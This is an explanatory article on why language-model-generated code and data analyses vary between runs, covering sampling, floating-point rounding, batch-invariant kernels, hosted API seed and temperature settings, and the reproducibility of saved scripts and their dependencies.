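# Non-determinism, reproducibility and error propagation in code and data analysis produced by language models

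## What can differ between two runs, and what counts as reproducible

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write a good deal of the code people use to clean, combine and analyse data. A model that receives the same request twice can write two different programs. This is an example of non-determinism, which means that the same input does not always lead to the same output. Both programs may run without errors and still return different numbers, perhaps because one dropped incomplete records and the other kept them. Most analyses also have several steps, each using the output of the step before, so a mistake near the start can affect the final figure, which is called error propagation. Whether such an analysis counts as reproducible depends on what has to be the same between runs, and people define this in several different ways.

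### How a model writes a program

A run is one complete execution of a task, from the prompt (the request given to the model) to the final output. The model writes its program one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text.

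Temperature is the setting that controls how often the decoder picks something other than the most probable token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why these systems vary, give the formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $T$ the temperature. In the worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token gets a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and takes the most probable token every time.

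Even rare departures from the most likely token add up over the length of a program. If that token had a 99% chance of being chosen at each of 500 steps, fewer than one run in a hundred would choose it every time. Once one token differs, the model computes all its later scores from a different text.

Sampling is repeatable in principle. The random draws come from an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The same model, prompt, seed and arithmetic therefore produce the same tokens. The arithmetic is hard to keep the same, because on a shared server the token scores can shift slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling, even at temperature zero.

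### What agents and pipelines add

An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool or runs code, reads the result and chooses the next step. A data-analysis agent might write a Python script, run it, read the error message, repair the script and then summarise the output. The model computes its next tokens from text that includes these earlier results, so a different tool call early on returns different information and can change the rest of the run. Runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to sampling. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a database row or a web page can change between two runs even if the seed is fixed.

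Data analysis usually takes the form of a pipeline, a series of steps in which each uses the output of an earlier one. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, built a realistic one around public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The model had to:

1. join 12 yearly files into one dataset;
2. find reappointments by matching name, position and organisation;
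3. compute a reappointment rate for each organisation and year;
4. fit a regression of that rate on the total number of appointments;
5. draw a scatter plot with the regression line.

Cui and Alexander gave the task to six models at up to four temperatures, with ten runs for each configuration and 480 in all. The instructions, like those a manager gives a junior analyst, left some choices open. For example, the sort order of the records affects which one counts as a person's first appointment, and keeping or dropping records without an organisation name changes the regression sample. A point where two or more choices are defensible is a fork. Runs with identical settings still produced different results, even at temperature zero.

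### Four levels of agreement

The strictest level of reproducibility is identical text, where two programs match character for character. Identical behaviour means that they produce the same output for every possible input, even if their style or structure differs. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (2026) defines functional equivalence this way. Identical numbers is a weaker condition, because the programs only need to produce the same results on the data at hand. At the loosest level, two runs lead to the same answer to the research question, even if their exact figures differ.

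Suppose a company wants to know whether it has more than 30 open accounts. One run produces a database query ending in `WHERE status = 'active'`, and another produces one ending in `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')`. (The two conditions come from Hydari and Iqbal; the company and its accounts are invented.) In January the table holds 40 active accounts and no pending ones, so both queries return 40, and someone who sees only the output can't tell that the queries differ. In February ten pending accounts are added, and the queries return 40 and 50. Both results are still above 30, so the conclusion is the same, but with a threshold of 45 the two runs would have reached different conclusions.

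Differences in wording between runs are a poor guide to differences in accuracy or behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models on school mathematics problems with and without prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin alike. The wording changed in 34 to 47% of the answers, but net accuracy hardly moved, although 1.1 to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong. The gap is wider for agents. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the agents' prose matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even in runs whose behaviour was consistent.

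It is hard to establish that two programs behave identically, because nobody can try every input. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compared original programs with models' rewrites by running both on the same generated inputs. The rewrites were supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, but 19 to 35% of them changed it, depending on the model. Newer models than those tested, which included GPT-4o, may well do better, but checking their rewrites is still difficult.

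Whether a numerical result counts as reproduced depends on how much deviation is allowed. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, rechecked published claims from 143 papers. They called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the one reported in the paper, and approximately reproduced if the deviation was at most 15%, or .05 for a p-value. Of the papers, 53.6% met the strict standard and 73.5% met the looser one.

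Human analysts who reanalyse the same data often reach the original conclusion with a different effect size. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) had 457 analysts reanalyse the data behind 100 published studies, with at least five analysts per study. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect size within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, but 74% led to the original conclusion.

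Runs can agree on a conclusion even when their estimates differ, though. In the New Brunswick data, most runs found no statistically significant relationship, as did the human analyst, but Cui and Alexander report slopes that differed in size and even in sign. A few runs did reach the usual threshold for significance, and a reader who saw only one of those would have come away with a different finding.

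### Rerunning, re-asking and replicating

Rerunning means executing the saved code again on the same data, without using a language model. Re-asking means giving the model the same request and data again and letting it write new code. Replicating means studying the same question with independent data.

The established terms overlap with these but were not designed to match them. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability to new data. Rerunning an analysis tests reproducibility in this sense. Usage is looser, and the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that some of the center's own "reproducibility projects" collected new data. It also adds a third term, robustness, for studying the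 same question and data with "justifiable alternative analyses".

Robustness is the concept closest to re-asking a model, but the match is imperfect because a model that writes a new analysis may make different defensible choices, or it may make a mistake that no competent analyst would defend. Comparing the two outputs does not show which happened.

A study can be repeatable in one sense but not in another. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) analyzes 320 programs collected from two fixed model versions at temperature 1.0. The analysis of the saved responses involves no model and gives the same numbers each time, but the researchers warn readers not to expect the whole study to reproduce bit for bit. That seems the right way to present such work, because the saved programs are data, like survey answers, which nobody expects to be identical when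 the survey is repeated.

Saving the code makes a large difference. When Miske and colleagues had both the original data and code, they could precisely reproduce about three quarters of papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from its sources and write new code, the share fell to about one in nine. Across a large programme of such checks in the social sciences, the Center for Open Science found only modest correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability, so success at one kind of repetition is weak evidence of success at another.

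### Consistent and wrong

Agreement between repeated runs is only partial evidence that a result is correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as separate from capability. For example, two agents might each solve half of ten tasks on average. One solves the same five on every attempt and always fails the other five, while the other has an even chance on each task. The first agent is perfectly consistent, but half of its results are wrong.

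In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) measured how often this happens. Agents built on four models answered 200 questions ten times each, searching for and retrieving documents. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The table gives the share of questions in each cell, as a range across the four models, and leaves out questions with exactly three sequences.

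| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | 25–68% | 5.5–10% |
| **Inconsistent** | 8–38% | 6–19% |

Models were right on 82 to 87% of the questions they answered consistently, against 41 to 65% of those they answered inconsistently. Some consistent answers were still wrong, and these made up the largest share of errors for the steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were 61% of its errors, against 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, which varied far more. Some of these errors came from the scoring, which compared strings. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but worded differently. These percentages come from question answering and may not hold for data analysis.

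The same thing may have happened in the New Brunswick task. Cui and Alexander found that when the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower. This does not prove the models wrong, because the human analysis is only one defensible approach. But since the differences are mostly in one direction, averaging more runs will not cancel them out.

Errors of this kind are especially hard to catch when they are silent, meaning that they raise no exception and yield a plausible but wrong output. In an example from *Fail Loudly* (2026), an operation succeeds and returns a well-formed table of 25 rows with the wrong records matched to each other.

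### What each use requires

For a software test, two runs must produce programs that behave identically on the tested inputs, but the programs' text can differ. For agents, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* recommends testing tool names and argument patterns but not the prose.

Rerunning the saved code for a published estimate should return the same numbers, up to rounding or a tolerance fixed in advance. This shows that the estimate came from the code, but not that another request to the model would have led to a similar estimate. To check this, Cui and Alexander advise repeating the request several times and looking at the whole distribution of results. If the paper claims only the direction of an effect, it may be enough for that direction to hold across the runs, but a claim about the effect's size also requires the estimates to be close together.

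A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it can be reproducible even when individual answers change, as long as the average stays within a stated interval over repeated runs. Verma calls this statistical reproducibility. One run is not enough to establish it. In Mehta's data, rankings based on single runs put models in the wrong order 29.3% of the time.

An audit that has to reconstruct exactly what happened is the strictest case, because even the text must match. Verma lists what to record for such a replay, including the exact model version, the raw bytes of the prompt, the hardware and the other requests in the same batch, but recording everything on the list still does not guarantee success. Customers of a hosted model can rarely obtain all of this information, but they can keep the trace, which is the record of the code, queries, tool calls and intermediate results of the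 original run. An auditor can then inspect that run without making the model repeat it.

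## Making the model give the same output twice

A model reliably produces the same text twice only if both runs have the same random draws, arithmetic rounding, batch of requests that the server handles together, graphics processors (GPUs) and model version. People who run a model on their own server can now control nearly all of this, but doing so slows the server. Customers of a hosted model control much less, and some providers withdrew settings during 2026.

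### Random sampling

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of variation and the easiest to remove. At temperature zero, the decoder makes no random draws. Above zero, a fixed seed should produce the same draws each time, but this takes extra care on a shared server. Many models run on PyTorch, whose standard sampling function can make different draws depending on the other requests in the batch.

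LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. For each candidate token, SGLang computes a random-looking number from the seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the added numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing from the model's probabilities. The added numbers depend only on the request and its seed, so other requests can't affect them.

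Contrary to a common assumption, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make the output identical every time, because the model's token scores can differ between runs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. The result depends on where it starts:

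$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000 both times, so both fours disappear. In the second line, the fours add up to 8 first, and 1008 rounds to 1010.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fractional digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Added together first, the two small numbers make 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If the computer adds them to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the result is 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result. Higher precision doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the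 order of addition in FP32 still affects the last binary digits of the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

A long sum can give different results depending on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a short program that adds eight numbers whose true total is zero. Over 10,000 random orderings, it returned 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

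### From a rounding error to a different program

Errors this small matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues examined the point where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The decoder took the most probable token both times, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

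Once two outputs differ by one token, they diverge quickly. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to the model Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then sent them again under normal load, where the server batches requests. Each answer was 512 tokens long. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no further tokens before differing again.

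The first difference between two versions of a program might be a variable name, which doesn't affect the results. It might also be the start of a comment about missing values, after which one version drops incomplete records and the other fills them in.

### Why the order changes

A server usually processes many requests together as a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU. The GPU does the arithmetic with small programs called kernels, such as one that multiplies matrices. A kernel can give each processor core whole sums to compute when the batch is large. This would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the kernel may instead split each sum into parts, compute them on different cores and add the results. Each way of splitting the sum rounds differently, so the scores for one person's request can depend on how many other people are using the server.

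Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

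Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, also at temperature zero. They tested all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, each at three precisions. The table shows results for two of the models on the hardest programming problems, from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers.

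| Format | Reasoning model: problems where the 12 texts differed | Average token of first difference | Other model: problems where the 12 texts differed | Average token of first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 100% | 44 | 95% | 44 |
| FP16 | 100% | 216 | 50% | 137 |
| FP32 | 24% | 5,808 | 0% | – |

Even in FP32, the reasoning model's texts differed on about a quarter of these problems. Its answers can run to more than 30,000 tokens, which leaves a lot of room for a near-tie. (Accuracy was much steadier in FP32 than in BF16, where changing the setting alone could also move benchmark scores.)

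The two groups appear at first to disagree about the cause. Yuan and colleagues blame rounding and write that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of a common mistake. The lab repeated a matrix multiplication on the same GPU and got exactly the same bits every time, whereas the results would have varied if the order depended on which thread finished first. According to the lab, the kernels that generate text almost never depend on which core finishes first, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers.

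The lab is probably right about the threads. Yuan and colleagues' own experiment fits its explanation, since batch size, GPU count and GPU type can all change the order of addition, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Remedies therefore either keep the order fixed or make the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

Batch invariance means that a request gets exactly the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. To achieve this, engineers replace each kernel that adds up long sums with one that always splits them the same way. For matrix multiplication, this can mean using one configuration for every batch size. Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, is harder because a long text has to be split to be processed quickly. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces and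 lets their number vary. A sum over 1,000 positions always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

The lab's own version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers on one GPU, up from 26 in normal mode. LMSYS reports that SGLang's version took 34% longer on average, with most tests between 25% and 45%. Gond and colleagues measured the throughput of the same feature and found that SGLang generated 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second. The two measurements roughly agree, since a job that takes 34% longer produces about a quarter fewer tokens per second.

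Performance can be worse than these averages. In SGLang, a single request for a deterministic answer forces the whole batch through the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the rate fell to 415.

Users can switch the feature on with a single setting. In vLLM, another widely used serving program, they set the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1. As of late 2026, vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists the models on which the developers have tested it. SGLang uses the flag `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's documentation, this flag also sets a default seed of 42, and users who want several different but repeatable answers can give each request its own seed.

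### Changing the number of GPUs

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same output when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often need several GPUs, and a common method, tensor parallelism, splits the weights of each layer between them. For some layers, each GPU then computes part of every sum, and the server adds the parts together. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the additions are grouped.

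In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran mathematics problems on one, two, four and eight GPUs, with three batch sizes each and the same seed throughout. With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B produced 12 different texts per problem, one for every setting. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to about eight. With one or two GPUs, the text no longer depended on the batch size, but one GPU still gave a different text from two. With four or eight GPUs, changing the batch size still changed the text.

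Their remedy is to add in the pattern of a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts:

$$\big((a_1 + a_2) + (a_3 + a_4)\big) + \big((a_5 + a_6) + (a_7 + a_8)\big)$$

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two can take one half each, and four can take one pair each. The brackets don't move, so the rounding is the same each time. With the tree kernels added to the batch-invariant ones, all 12 settings gave the same text. On four GPUs, answers took 22 to 63% longer with both than in normal mode, and the tree kernels accounted for 5 to 30 percentage points of that.

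Most users don't need this because they can keep the number of GPUs constant and record it. vLLM now also fixes the order in which it combines results from several GPUs, so batch size should no longer affect the output as long as the number of GPUs stays the same. The documentation mentions one exception, for models with unusual layer sizes, but none of the tested models has them.

The effect of GPU type is harder to remove, because different chips can use different low-level instructions for the same multiplication. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even a plain matrix multiplication in PyTorch may return a different value on another GPU or in another version of the library. Anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly should therefore also record the GPU model and software versions.

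### More precise arithmetic

The other kind of remedy reduces the rounding error without changing the order of operations. Running everything in FP32 does this, but Yuan and colleagues found that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They built a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers differed between settings. It doesn't save time, because the arithmetic is still in FP32.

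Higher precision makes changed tokens rare but, unlike a fixed order, does not guarantee identical output. A long enough answer may still contain a changed token. The advantage of higher precision is that it also helps when the hardware changes. The FP32 results in the table above cover two types of GPU, although Yuan and colleagues tested LayerCast on only one.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

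Gond and colleagues take a different approach with LLM-42, a modified version of SGLang. They let the server generate text in the fast, unreliable way and then check it. The server:

1. generates a stretch of tokens, perhaps 32 or 64, in normal mode;
2. runs the stretch through the same model again in a block of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same;
3. keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, and discards the rest;
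4. replaces the stored intermediate values with those from the check and continues from there.

The user receives only checked tokens. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens in a stretch at once. Mismatches are also uncommon, and more than half of the requests needed no correction.

The main benefit is that the server does most of the work only for requests that need a repeatable answer. In the test where one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in normal mode and 415 with SGLang's own feature. Even when every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's feature in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. The server recomputed at most 11% of tokens when all requests were available at the start. With live traffic, the share was typically above 6% because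 batch sizes change more.

LLM-42 is a prototype, and the speed figures come from a single model with 8 billion parameters. Each check briefly stops all other requests, and the server can't reuse stored work between requests that begin with the same text. That could add a lot of computation for an agent, which sends a long and mostly unchanged history at every step.

### What users of a hosted model can control

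People who use a model through a provider's programming interface (API) can apply these remedies only if the provider adopts them. Otherwise, they can choose only the temperature, the seed and the model version, and support for all three varies.

Setting the temperature to zero has never guaranteed identical output. In September 2025 Anthropic's API reference warned that even then results "will not be fully deterministic". Some newer models don't accept the setting at all. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* both list temperature among the removed parameters, along with two others that restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore these settings, and that Google plans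 to return an error for them in future models.

An error is better than a temperature setting that has no effect, because the user finds out that the setting didn't work. A non-default temperature makes requests to Claude Opus 4.7 fail, according to a user's summary in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude 5 Sonnet, so old code that asks for temperature zero keeps running without an error. Software between the user and the provider can cause the same problem. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in Agno's agent library, which treated an explicit 0 as an empty field. Requests then went out at the default temperature, near 1.

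Most providers make only a best effort to return the same output for the same seed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* uses the phrase "best effort" and adds that the company doesn't guarantee a deterministic output. OpenAI introduced its seed in 2023 with a similar caveat, together with a `system_fingerprint`, a code in each response that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warned that some variation was "not uncommon" even then.

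OpenAI may also be phasing out its seed parameter. Users on the company's forum report that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*) and that the newer Responses interface doesn't support it (*Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API*). Cohere makes the strongest promise of these companies. According to its documentation, consecutive requests with the same seed produce the same tokens, but a model update may change them.

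Fixing the model version guards against updates to the model. Some providers offer model names that include a release date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` in Anthropic's migration guide, and a user who requests that name should not be moved to a newer release without notice. The dated name doesn't fix the server configuration, however. According to OpenAI's guide, the numerical configuration of its servers changes a few times a year, which could alter the output even if the model's weights stay the same.

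The prompt has to match too, which is easy to get wrong with agents. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the text a model receives may include memory, retrieved documents and a list of tools, all of which can change while the user's question stays the same. Repeating a request therefore requires a saved copy of everything the program sent. A useful test is to send the same request 20 times and count the distinct answers, which takes minutes on any provider. SGLang's developers test their deterministic mode in much the same way. Two different answers prove that the service isn't deterministic, although 20 identical answers don't prove that it is.

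If exact replay is required, the realistic choice today is a model with public weights on a server the user controls.

### Faults in the server

A server can also return bad output because of a bug. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. In one of them, vLLM mishandled the attention step of Google's Gemma 3, and the model's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark dropped by nearly 30%. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

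In one example of this bug, the model was pricing a food order. It correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for crisps and $2 for biscuits, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. The same model running on a reference program got $29. A reader would probably blame the model for the error rather than the bug.

Gu and colleagues studied the 70 cases that developers had closed. They attribute about 19% of the causes to limited numerical precision and the rest to mistakes in the serving program, its version of the model or the kernels. Deterministic mode doesn't protect against such mistakes, because a faulty server can return the same wrong answer every time. Comparing the server's output with that of a second program is a better test, and developers did this in about half of the cases. Users with their own server can do the same on a small scale. They can run a few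 dozen questions with known answers through both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, a slower library that often serves as the reference, and repeat this after each upgrade.

### One draw out of many

Repeatable output helps with debugging, because a developer who changes the prompt and gets a different program knows that server load didn't cause the difference. It also lets an auditor regenerate a disputed answer. But the repeated answer is only one of those the model could have given, and it contains no information about the others.

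In the Feynman test, the most common of the 80 texts appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs. After the switch to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. The model's confidence had not increased, and adding the same numbers in a different, equally valid order could have produced another text. With sampling, the choice of text is even more arbitrary, since there is no reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43.

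In the New Brunswick analysis, only a few runs found a significant slope. If an analyst had fixed a seed that produced one of those runs, every repetition would have returned the same slope and the finding would have looked reliable, even though a small change to the wording of the prompt might have made it disappear.

Yuan and colleagues, whose work helped make single runs repeatable, recommend that researchers with enough computing power run the model many times with random sampling and report the average with error bars. They suggest FP32 at temperature zero for researchers who can run it only once.

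## Making the generated program run again elsewhere

Most analysts don't need the model to write the same program twice, because they can save the program and run it again without the model. Token scores and server load no longer affect the saved program, but it still depends on its environment, meaning the operating system, packages, versions, data files and settings it needs to run. These differ between machines and change over time on a single machine.

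### Asking again or keeping the script

Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026), in *FlashScript*, compared the two options on 120 small analysis tasks, such as plotting a metric if it has fallen by more than a given percentage. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did each task three times. Only 82% of repeat runs ended in the same state as the first run, and the agent got all three runs right on 79% of tasks. A coding agent then turned one good run of each type of task into a Python program. The programs gave the right result and made the same tool calls in every run, and used about 70 times fewer input tokens than the agent.

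These programs could still call the model at fixed points, for instance to work out which sheet of a workbook "LA" refers to. A script with no model calls varies even less, but it handles only requests its author planned for. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) gives the example of a script that is likely to break when a user rewords the request and names a different alarm. Sabouri and colleagues found that programs written from a single run similarly failed on some new tasks of the same type. When the coding agent also had the general form of the request, its programs solved all 108 new tasks.

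Saving a procedure also saves any mistakes in it. One task asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but the agent's original run compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer that time, so the grader accepted the run. Written instructions based on that run kept the shortcut, and an agent following them got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for an agent with no instructions.

Asking the model again shows how much the result depends on its choices, as in Cui and Alexander's New Brunswick task, which rerunning a frozen script can't do. A frozen script is better for recurring work and for figures that other people must be able to check. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that after about 17 uses, generating the code once had used fewer tokens than calling the model every time. But to read messy invoices, their program still had to call the model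 on each document, and the results of those calls can vary.

The drawback of a saved script is maintenance. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) points out that someone has to install the language and packages and configure the machine.

### Running on a clean machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents describe the environment well enough for someone else to run their programs. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini the same 100 prompts, each asking for a Python, JavaScript or Java project with complete code and a full list of packages and versions. For each project, they then reset a machine to a basic Ubuntu system, installed only the listed packages and started the program. They call the share of projects that run this way without manual fixes "executable reliability".

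Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. The other 95 include 14 that started but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Faults in the code, including wrong file paths, variables without a starting value and malformed configuration files, caused 50. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process.

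Vangala and colleagues distinguish three layers of dependencies, the packages that a program relies on. In one of their machine learning projects, the layers were:

- claimed dependencies, which the agent listed: scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib;
- working dependencies, which also include packages that the agent forgot to list: the same three plus NumPy;
- runtime dependencies, which include everything that those packages load in turn: 52 packages.

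Leaving out NumPy would probably not have stopped this program, because pandas installs it anyway. The agent's list also fixed no version for most of the 52 packages, which is a bigger problem for a later rerun. An installer may pick newer releases next year, and the program may then crash or calculate something differently.

Vangala and colleagues report that projects used, on average, about 13.5 times as many packages at run time as the agents declared. That number is unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. It is the simple average of 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, but a chart in the same paper shows 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5. The paper also gives two counts of projects with incomplete package lists, 13% and 13 projects (4.3%). The breakdown by agent supports the lower count.

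In a later, larger study from the same laboratory, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) used 50 tasks, each in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. None of the tasks needed an outside service. When a program failed, they returned the error message to the agent, for up to ten rounds of repair. They also redefined the layers as the packages the agent declares, those the package manager installs and those the program loads.

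First attempts were still unreliable. Claude Code's programs ran first time on 86% of the Python tasks but only 18% of the Java ones. Claude's Java rate in the earlier study was 80%. Gemini's Python rate fell from 100% to 32% between the studies. The tasks and prompts had changed, so these figures don't show that the agents got worse, but they are a good reason not to choose an agent from such a ranking. After repairs, every agent succeeded on at least 94% of tasks in every language. An agent that can run its program in a clean environment and read the errors will therefore nearly always get it to start.

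The package lists were still poor. In Python, the first list included on average 71% of the packages that the program loaded. The ratio of installed to declared packages averaged 2.06 in Python, 3.97 in Java and 11.40 in JavaScript. For example, a Python list containing only pandas gives a ratio of 6, because the installer adds five more packages. These ratios aren't comparable with the earlier 13.5, partly because the new prompt required agents to list indirect dependencies too.

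The lists also changed from one request to the next. Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code every task three times in separate conversations, and it never declared the same set of packages all three times. For a Python task, the three lists contained 5.5 different packages on average, of which 0.2 appeared in all three. A package list from one run may therefore not fit the program from another.

Many of these packages were unnecessary. On tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone, Claude added outside packages about 92% of the time. A user can reduce the problem by asking for as few packages as possible.

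Some requirements don't appear in a package list. Of Claude's 32 failed first attempts in C++, 28 needed a system library, such as one for encryption, to be installed already. The Python image package OpenCV causes the same problem because it needs a graphics library from the operating system. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists other obstacles that an agent met when rerunning researchers' published code. Some projects needed Stata, a commercial statistics program, and others referred to folders on the original author's computer or lacked a data file.

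### What still varies inside a frozen script

A script can run without errors on a clean machine and still give a different answer each time. The following lines, from an invented sales analysis, contain several possible causes:

```python
orders = con.sql("SELECT * FROM orders JOIN customers USING (customer_id)").df()
first  = orders.drop_duplicates("customer_id")      # keep one order per customer
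recent = first[first["date"] > pd.Timestamp.now() - pd.Timedelta(days=30)]
sample = recent.sample(1000)                        # pick 1,000 at random
rates  = pd.read_json(RATES_URL)                    # download exchange rates
```

The random sample has no seed, so each run picks different orders. If order values have a standard deviation of $50, the sample's average order value will typically differ by about $2 between two runs. Writing `sample(1000, random_state=42)` repeats the draw only if the rows are in the same sequence, because the seed selects positions in the table rather than particular orders. Even with a seed, moving from a CPU to a GPU can change the result, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) notes for model training in PyTorch.

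The database query returns rows in no fixed order. PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows* warns that, without an explicit sort, the order "must not be relied on". DuckDB, an analytical database, splits a query across processor cores, and its documentation warns that the order of results can change between runs. `drop_duplicates` keeps the first row for each customer, so a customer with two orders might contribute a $20 order to the first run and a $90 order to the second.

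ThinkR's *DuckDB + dbplyr* (2026) describes this fault in a billing pipeline. The code had passed its tests, but on the next run a few rows had moved and a few amounts had changed places. Sorting by enough columns to break every tie fixes the problem. In the example above, a customer's two orders share the same `customer_id`, so the sort also needs a unique order number.

Models do write code with this fault. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Mistral model write tests for four database systems. They inspected 115 tests that passed on some runs and failed on others with no change to the code. Of these, 72 relied on an order that the system doesn't guarantee. Both models are old now, and the share may be lower in code that uses databases less.

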